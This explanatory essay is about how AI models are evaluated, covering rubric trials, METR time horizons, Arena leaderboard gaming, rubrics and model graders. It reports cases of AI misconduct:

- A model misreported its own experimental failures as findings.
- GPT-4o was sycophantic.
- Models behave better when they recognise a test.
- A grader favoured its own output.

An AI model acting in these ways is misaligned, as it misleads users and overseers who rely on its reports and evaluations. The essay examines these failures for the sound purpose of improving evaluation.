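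Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 percent of the items on the rubric. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items. The models proposed promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who got that report would have to find the mistake before using any of it, which takes time even if most of the report is sound.

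In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data center about as well as a contractor would.

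Some of the gap of 17 points could be luck, because the test is small. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks would be about 7.5 points. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for a gap of 17, though it could easily produce a gap of 5. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, whose staff were in effect assessing possible replacements for themselves and may have been strict. But strict marking would lower all the scores, so it wouldn't easily explain why two models with the same index score did so differently.

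According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original test tasks, which are easier and simpler to check.

### Where scores and results have risen together

Mathematics is the best counterexample to all this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath for a model that had already helped solve long-open problems. As models have gone from poor scores on such tests to near mastery over the past few years, they have also begun to solve famous problems.

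An open problem in mathematics resembles a test question because somebody has already stated it precisely, the model doesn't need to ask anyone for more information, and a mathematician or a computer can check the proof. Checking also makes unreliable models useful. If a model has a 5 percent chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99 percent, and the checker can reject the failed attempts. A patient who asks a model about a blood test gets one answer and has no comparable way to check it.

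Other evidence of progress comes mostly from work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Three of them had sped up, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

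METR's time horizons put progress in units that are easier to relate to work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$t$ is the time a person needs, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. When $\beta$ is larger, success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours.

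In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided within two months that this was much too low. A change this large very probably affects what people can do with the models, and the developers in METR's follow-up trial had started to work faster.

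The rest of the report's title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, so tests contain few long tasks, and some of their lengths are guesses. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

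METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and the results were less impressive. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' evaluation designs have still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

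### What the test leaves out

Many of the standards people apply at work aren't written down. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 plenty of examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, and the model produced a chart with too much information in it. Epoch's own designer drew a simple one. Nobody had told either of them how much information to include. The maintainers in METR's check applied similar unwritten standards when they rejected working code. To mark a test automatically, its designer has to leave these standards out or turn them into explicit rules, and a model can follow the rules and still produce something a colleague would send back.

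Better models can make these faults harder to notice. The Decoder reports that in the test of 91 tasks, weaker models overlooked whole files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. A busy manager would notice the weaker models' failures at a glance but might easily approve work that lacked those details.

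Test tasks are also tidier than the work they come from. OpenAI points out that coding benchmarks take their tasks from projects in which contributors and maintainers often discussed a change at length, so the written description may not match the resulting tests. METR's tasks avoid this by being self-contained, but METR (2026) acknowledges that this leaves out the collaboration that most months-long human projects require. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three or four days of work that includes meetings, changed instructions and waiting for colleagues to reply.

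Models can also often recognise a test and behave better in it than they otherwise would, so a good result on a safety test may not carry over to ordinary use.

These omissions are reasons to watch what happens after release, as Weidinger and colleagues recommend, but they don't all affect the same uses. Someone who wants a program that sorts a list has few unwritten standards and can run the program to see whether it works.

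### When a score does predict

A score can forecast results well across a wide range of models and badly among the few that a buyer is considering. Suppose scores and real results have a correlation of $r$ across all models, and the scores of the models on the shortlist are only $u$ times as spread out. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation within the shortlist is

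$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.9 across all models falls to about 0.38 within a shortlist whose scores are one-fifth as spread out. The scatter around the trend line is just as large, but the differences in score are too small to stand out from it. This may be why the Epoch Capabilities Index tracks progress over several years well but didn't separate the two leading models on Epoch's own work. A buyer can use the index with some confidence to reject a model from 2024, but not to choose between models a point or two apart.

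A narrower score can help if it covers the work in question. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A software company that relied on the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering. Even the software score is made up of benchmarks, so a company that cares about readable code would still have to look at some of the code the models write.

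The most direct way to find out whether a model can do a job is to try it on that job. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Such a result is good evidence of how the model will do on similar charts, because the test uses the same tasks, human judges and standard as daily work, but it is little help in predicting performance on other kinds of graphics, such as those that Fable 5.1 cluttered.

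Testing a chatbot in a hospital means running a trial with patients, which can be expensive. If one chatbot gets 65 percent of patients to book a repeat test and another gets 70 percent, the hospital would need roughly 1,400 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It can't run a trial that large every time a developer releases a new version, but it could record which features of the answers were associated with more bookings, such as an instruction in the first sentence, and score later versions on those features.

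Doctors do something similar when they treat high blood pressure. They can't wait to see who has a stroke, but trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so they go by the blood pressure reading. The hospital would still have to repeat its trial now and then, because a developer who learned how answers were scored could train a model to open every answer with an instruction, including answers to patients who don't need to do anything.

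## Do leaderboard votes capture the quality of open-ended answers?

Developers can train a model to win votes, just as they can train it for an automatic test. Arena's critics argue that voters reward length, confidence and flattery, all of which this training can produce. They also argue that large companies have had more chances than others to get a high score, and that a handful of votes can decide which model comes first. These problems need different remedies, because equal rules for all companies wouldn't help voters notice false claims, and a perfect vote count would still measure what people liked.

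### Publishing the best of several scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons on Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a developer could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site, under labels that hid their maker, and publish only the best score. In March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the site. Singh and colleagues found 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. They began investigating because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this stake in the result.

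Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each with a true rating of 1,200. A limited number of votes gives only a rough estimate, so each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Some versions get lucky, and the developer publishes the luckiest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, and the published rating is too high by

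$$1.54 \times 15 \approx 23 \text{ points}$$

With 27 versions, the score would be about 30 points too high. A model with a 23-point lead wins only 53 percent of the votes, an advantage few users would notice, but that lead can move it past several rivals where ratings are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

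The bias shrinks as each version gets more votes. An error of 15 points corresponds to roughly 540 votes against evenly matched opponents. With 3,000 votes, the error falls to about 6 points, and the best of ten equal versions would score only about 10 points too high. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

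Different versions of a model also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case choosing the better version is a sensible use of testing. But a developer who enters only one version has to guess which one voters will prefer.

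### Who gets the data

Each comparison also gives a developer a real user request to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. A developer gets a larger share if it tests models privately or if Arena shows its models more often. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, appeared in more than 3.3 percent.

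Arena data is more valuable because visitors repeat some requests. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate the advantage of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three data mixtures and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, with a language model as the judge. The model beat a rival 23.5 percent of the time with no Arena data in the mixture, 42.7 percent with 30 percent Arena data, and 49.9 percent with 70 percent. The paper's headline gain of "112 percent" is the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9.

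The same training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. They may be right, but a model that has learned to answer Arena's visitors may also have become more helpful to other people with similar requests, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's old results still affect the other ratings. In a simulation with four models, the mix of requests changed halfway through, and retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking.

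### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Open models get little of the data | Open models account for 40.9 percent | The critics' own figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6 percent, so the dispute is mostly about what counts as open |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive | Convincing about the size, but it concedes that the bias exists |
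| One model got two different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise | True, but a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise |
| Large companies get special treatment | Anyone may test as many versions as the site has room for, and Cohere tested nine in early 2025 | The same permission is worth more to a company with many versions to test |
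| The testing policy was secret | It had been public since March 2024 | Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, so the old policy was unclear on the main point |
| Arena data can more than double performance | The experiment used ArenaHard and a model as judge, without human votes | Correct, and the effect on the real leaderboard remains unknown |
| Arena shows leading companies' models more often | It shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use | A reasonable motive, but those companies still get more data |

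Arena did change some of its rules. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a broader rule from September 2025, under which any model first tested anonymously by its developer keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough fresh votes.

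Arena hasn't accepted Singh and colleagues' first demand, that it publish every score, including those of private versions. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions in private and withdraw them, with no fixed limit. Arena also commits to sharing only "a fraction" of the site's data. The preliminary label is a warning about the bias, but it doesn't include the number of versions the developer tried, which readers would need to estimate the size of the bias.

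### How few votes can decide first place

Even if every developer had the same chances, the top of the ranking could depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed 57,477 Arena votes that ranked one version of GPT-4 first, just ahead of another. Removing two votes (0.003 percent of the total) reversed their order. The second-placed version had lost both of those votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

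Huang and colleagues chose the two votes deliberately, so their result is a worst case. Their software estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and recalculates the ratings to confirm that the order has changed. Suppose model A beats model B in 501 of 1,000 direct comparisons. Removing three of A's wins puts B ahead, although nothing is wrong with any of the votes. If A had won 600, reversing the result would require removing 201 of its wins.

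The method therefore shows how close two models are, and whether a few odd votes could account for their order. It doesn't show that the ranking as a whole is random or that anyone has tampered with it. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that changing a few votes at random hardly affected the overall order. They also looked for changes that would put the lower of two neighbouring models ahead by more than the margins of error. This took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing their order, though still less than 5 percent of the votes on several datasets.

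The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human judgements, or 2.74 percent, to change the leader. They think this is probably because experts judged the answers and the questions were designed to tell models apart. But their MT-bench data cover only six models, and with so few competitors the top two are likely to be further apart. In the same check on professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games reversed the top two teams. Most people would still treat basketball results as some evidence of which teams are good, though they might be less sure which team was best.

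Users can partly deal with this by treating close neighbours as tied, as Arena's rank spreads encourage. But Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards on which one model stood alone at the top after allowing for margins of error, then lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes. Fragility matters most when somebody wants a particular result, and Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that people can deliberately manipulate leaderboards of this kind.

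### What wins votes

More votes would make the order of two models more certain, but they wouldn't show why people preferred one. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed it was the model Meta was releasing. The public version gave shorter, plainer answers with fewer emoji. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

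Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one people had voted for. Arena now requires a developer who gets a score before release to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, but the developer can still train a model to win votes and then release it. Voters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the chatty version, since they may have found its longer answers more helpful. Finding out would require checking whether those answers were also more accurate or complete.

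Arena's style control suggests that length and formatting account for part of some models' success, but their influence varies with the task. In *SocialArena* (2026), raters compared short role-play answers using detailed criteria and had to justify each choice in writing. The longer answer won 51.05 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The answers contained little formatting and usually differed in length by only a few words, so it's hard to tell how much the written reasons helped to prevent a bias towards longer answers. The position of an answer can also affect votes. SocialArena's raters chose the second answer somewhat more often than the first (43.6 against 39.2 percent), while Arena found a bias towards the left-hand answer in some of its votes.

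A confident tone is a more serious problem because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive tones. People noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers, so asking voters to pay attention to accuracy may not be enough. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) likewise concludes that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce correctness, honesty or safety.

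Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. It sells human evaluations of AI models, so it profits if developers lose faith in free public votes. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often Surge's reviewers disagree with each other. The Berkeley students who fact-checked votes for Chiang and colleagues agreed with voters much more often, but they compared a strong model with two weaker ones, and people disagree more when models are closely matched.

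### When approval becomes part of the training

A ChatGPT update provides a clear example of users approving of the wrong thing. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

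OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

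An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 8. If the total reward is the main score plus $w$ times approval, the honest answer wins 10.5 to 10 at $w = 0.5$. Raising the weight to $w = 1$, with the same scores, makes the flattering answer win 14 to 13.

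OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, comparing their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old version. The users seemed to like the update, and the automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could confirm this, and it launched the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when user tests look good.

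This doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is better evidence about the user test, which failed to detect the flattery, whatever its cause. Arena's visitors, by contrast, compare two answers from unnamed models and usually have no history with either. But they also vote soon after reading, when praise is still pleasant and nobody has acted on the advice.

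### The case for votes

Votes measure something real, and they do so consistently. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* followed 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters became harder to please. Among 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters became stricter over time, and those who joined later were stricter from their first vote, probably because better models had raised everyone's expectations. Yet among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Preferences between two answers therefore seem to keep their meaning when people's standards change, unlike ratings such as "acceptable".

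A model's record on Arena predicts reasonably well which answers similar users will choose on similar requests, but it predicts other people's choices less well. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data come only from people who chose to use Arena and then to vote. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors lean towards software developers. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. People can also judge a model differently after regular use than after a single comparison. An AI expert quoted by The Decoder found Claude 3.5 one of the best models for everyday work when it ranked much lower on Arena.

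Even this skewed sample includes requests that no test designer would have thought of. A designer could write 50 questions about letters without including one that a visitor to an open site might ask, such as how to apologise to a neighbour about a hedge without admitting that it was too high.

Arena can also correct some biases after people have voted. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons, and found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. It added both effects to the rating formula, much as it does with length and formatting. This works because software can record an answer's position and count its words, but it can't identify votes swayed by a convincing false claim unless somebody checks the claim.

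### What a voter can notice

A quick comparison is a good test of whether an answer is clear, has the right tone and does what the user asked. Someone who wants a four-sentence letter of condolence can see at once that a draft has nine sentences or sounds impersonal.

Voters can miss errors in an answer because people often ask about things they don't know. Checking claims before the vote, or including accuracy in the ranking as Arena now can, helps with false statements but not with omissions. An answer about a raised blood sugar result might contain five true statements but leave out the need for a repeat test, and a program that checks each statement would give it full marks. Somebody with medical knowledge has to decide what a complete answer should contain.

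Voters also can't judge originality across many answers, because each of them sees only two. Suppose 1,000 parents ask a chatbot for a bedtime story, and nearly all of them get a well-written tale about a lonely lighthouse keeper. Each parent may vote for it. A model that writes 1,000 different stories, each slightly less polished, would lose most of these votes, although a library or a school might much prefer it. This scenario is plausible, because *Artificial Hivemind* found that even different models often produce similar ideas. An evaluator could measure originality by collecting many answers to the same request and counting the distinct plots, or by showing each voter ten stories from each model at once.

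Finding out whether an answer was still useful a week later requires following up with the user. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Arena's rankings for agents, which draw on whole working sessions, come closer to measuring lasting usefulness than a vote does, but such measures can also be flawed. Until September 2026, one of them rewarded an agent for fixing a mistake after the user complained but gave no credit for getting the work right the first time. Arena changed the rule because agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score.

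A simple follow-up would give each person one model's answer at random and ask a week later whether it had helped. People would then report if a condolence letter had upset the family, or if business advice that sounded encouraging had lost them money. But a patient who still believes that an HbA1c of 49 is normal would say they were satisfied, so for medical advice someone also has to check whether the patient booked the test.

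## Can written criteria and model graders replace human judgement?

Evaluators now score much open-ended output with rubrics. Experts write the criteria for a good answer, a model grader decides whether an answer meets each one, and software adds up the points. Doctors, for example, can't read every answer that a chatbot gives about blood tests, but they can write a rubric once and have a model apply it.

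### Doctors write the list and a model does the marking

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors wrote its 48,562 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, the doctors came from 60 countries, and a harder subset of 1,000 conversations shows models' limits more clearly. Some criteria carry negative points, for things a good answer should avoid. An answer's score is

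$$\frac{\text{points for all the criteria it meets}}{\text{points for meeting every positive criterion}}$$

An invented item in the same style gives two answers for the patient whose HbA1c is 49. The first covers everything but also suggests borrowing a relative's diabetes tablets. The second only tells the patient, in plain words, to book a repeat test.

| Criterion (all invented) | Points available | Thorough answer with bad advice | Brief answer |
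|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to book a repeat test within two weeks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Explains that one raised result can't confirm diabetes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Says that the kidney results are normal | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explains what HbA1c measures | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Avoids unexplained medical terms | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests taking someone else's tablets | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 30** | | **21** | **15** |

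The dangerous answer scores 70 percent and the harmless one 50 percent, and any doctor who reads the table can see that something has gone wrong. The best argument for rubrics is that the standard is written down, so people can find its flaws and fix them before the next test. When 65 of 100 users vote for an answer, the tally doesn't include their reasons.

Model graders are also cheap. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) paid $997 for 4,806 assessments of scientific work by AI agents, or about 21 cents each, even though the graders opened four files on average before giving a score. Experts spend their time on the criteria, which need their knowledge, and software can apply them to every new model.

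Scoring criteria separately can reveal weaknesses that a single verdict hides. All nine models in K-Bench scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22 out of 10. Almost half of their attempts left no output file, though some requests needed only a written reply. A user who read only the fluent closing message might have missed both problems.

Repeating the same test can still produce a wrong score. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised its HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra because it had configured the earlier runs incorrectly.

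### What a list leaves out

A rubric gives points only for what its writers thought to list. An answer that puts the repeat test in its last paragraph gets the same 10 points as one that opens with it, although more patients may act on the second. Once the doctors noticed this, they could add a criterion about position. It is harder to see which criteria would be enough for a letter of condolence, which could name the person who died, recall a shared memory and offer help, yet still seem cold to the family.

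The weights are value judgements too. The dangerous answer would rank below the brief one only if the penalty for its advice about tablets exceeded 15 points. The doctors could instead give zero to any answer with dangerous advice, but then they would have to decide what counts as dangerous, and a strict rule might reward answers that say almost nothing. Choosing who makes these decisions means choosing who decides what a good answer is.

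Averages over many conversations can also hide rare failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Those models are from 2025, but averages can hide failures in newer models too.

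Developers can also use rubrics as a training signal. If each extra fact can earn points and length isn't penalized, a model will learn to mention everything, whether or not the patient needs it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't show that rubric training is the cause, but it fits Hong's finding that the model fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees despite its top scores on benchmarks.

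### Why 90 percent agreement can mean nothing

Evaluators usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of answers. Suppose doctors pass 90 answers out of 100. A grader that passes everything agrees with them 90 percent of the time, but it is useless because it catches none of the bad answers. Another grader that catches five of the ten bad answers but wrongly fails five good ones has the same agreement rate.

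Cohen's kappa distinguishes the two graders. It has the same form as the correction Bean and colleagues used for their reviewers, but it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater passes an answer. For the grader that passes everything, chance would give 90 percent agreement, so kappa is 0. For the other, chance would give $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.9 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$.

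*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that percentage agreement hardly distinguished the graders it compared, and recommends Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. Some graders that agreed well with people still gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. This can happen when a grader's mistakes are mostly in the same direction. A grader that passes everything gives a pass rate of 100 percent, while one that wrongly passes as many outputs as it wrongly fails gets the pass rate exactly right.

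A flawed test can give a high score to a grader that doesn't assess quality at all. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, had three experts judge 250 pairs of items, then found that the preferred item came first in 95.6 percent of them. A grader that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6 percent, and one that used a clue in the file names would have scored 91.2 percent. Shuffling the order removes the first problem. But even after shuffling, all five models got every pair right in the craft categories, such as books and brands, because those pairs were too easy to reveal differences between the models.

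Even when corrected for chance, agreement with human verdicts is only as good as those verdicts. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted model graders before anyone had properly checked their validity. Early studies showed that graders' scores correlated with human scores in existing datasets, but nobody had established that those human scores were valid. Vague instructions and missing definitions had been common in human evaluations for twenty years.

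Their main example is SummEval, a dataset of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The raters judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, comparing five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies used these ratings to validate graders but gave the graders different instructions. One study used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency. Another asked which of two summaries was "more fluent" without defining the term. When people and graders are given different instructions, a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

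Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that model graders tend to apply criteria differently from how the instructions define them, and that they confuse fluency with relevance. Newer models may follow instructions better, but that wouldn't fix the flaws in the human ratings.

### When two verdicts are reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* how the majority label can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong grader when raters could defend either verdict.

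Suppose 100 people judge whether an online comment is toxic. Ten think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 60 think either is reasonable. The usual rating form allows only one answer. If a quarter of the 60 choose "toxic", the count is 25 to 75 and the label becomes "not toxic", although 70 people consider "toxic" a reasonable verdict. The count would be the same if 25 people were sure the comment was toxic and the other 75 were sure it was not.

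Guerdan and colleagues write the relationship as

$$O = F(E\theta)$$

$\theta$ describes which verdicts people would defend after careful thought, $E$ adds their lapses of attention, and $F$ turns each person's defensible verdicts into a single choice. Evaluators normally see only $O$, the final count. They can't infer $\theta$ from it unless they know how often people make mistakes and how people choose when they could defend more than one verdict.

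Suppose a company wants to hide any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Of its 100 test comments, 60 are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly toxic, and 30 are like the one above. Grader P marks only the 10 as toxic, so it matches every official label. Grader Q marks all 40, so it matches 70 percent of the labels. The company would choose P because it matches more labels, even though P lets through 30 of the 40 comments the company wants to hide and Q catches all 40.

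Guerdan and colleagues tested this by having five commercial models rate the toxicity of real online comments. The usual method selected a grader that performed 34 percent worse than the one their own method selected. They recommend accounting for raters' uncertainty, for example by letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. The experiment covers only toxicity, and the loss may be smaller where raters are more certain. The right grader also depends on the policy. P would be the right choice for a company that wanted to hide only the comments most people call toxic when they have to choose.

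### Order, length and the grader's own work

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, from the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that the order and length of the answers could affect model graders' judgments, and that graders could favor their own output. The graders they studied are now obsolete, but newer ones still have these problems.

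The order in which two options appear still affects model graders considerably. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked leading models which of two research proposals was better and found that swapping the proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Evaluators can show each pair in both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did. But averaging doesn't make an order-sensitive model a good grader, because the models most sensitive to order tended to do worse on the test even after averaging.

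Recent figures for length bias are harder to find. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes a way to test eight graders for length bias, order effects, and the effects of using finer or coarser scales. An evaluator can also check for length bias by padding an answer with empty sentences and seeing whether its score rises.

To measure a grader's preference for its own work, evaluators have to separate favouritism from good work and from general strictness. Brueckner and colleagues do this with a comparison of gaps:

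$$\text{self-preference} = (\text{own gap as the grader scores it}) - (\text{own gap as the other graders score it})$$

On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.6-Sol scored its own work about 2.85 points higher on average than the other models' work. The other two graders also scored GPT-5.6-Sol's work higher, but by about 2.02 points. The difference, 0.83 points, is GPT-5.6-Sol's self-preference, and it appeared even though the graders couldn't see which model had done the work. For Grok 4.5 the figure was only 0.11. GPT-5.6-Sol may have recognised its own style, or it may give higher scores to the qualities it was trained to produce. Either way, a developer who uses its own model as the grader could unintentionally inflate that model's scores.

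### Three graders, one order and different marks

K-Bench comes from K-Dense, a company that runs an AI service for scientists. In August 2026, the company gave nine models 178 opening requests from its users, 70 percent of which came with files. The requests had no answer key, and nobody had written a separate rubric for each because the company had drawn them at random. Three graders applied one general rubric to all 1,602 attempts. A score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

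| Grader | Average score | Attempts marked fully successful | Models averaging 8 or more | Model ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 5.37 | 22% | 0 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 42% | 2 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.38 | 49% | 2 | Claude Opus 5 |

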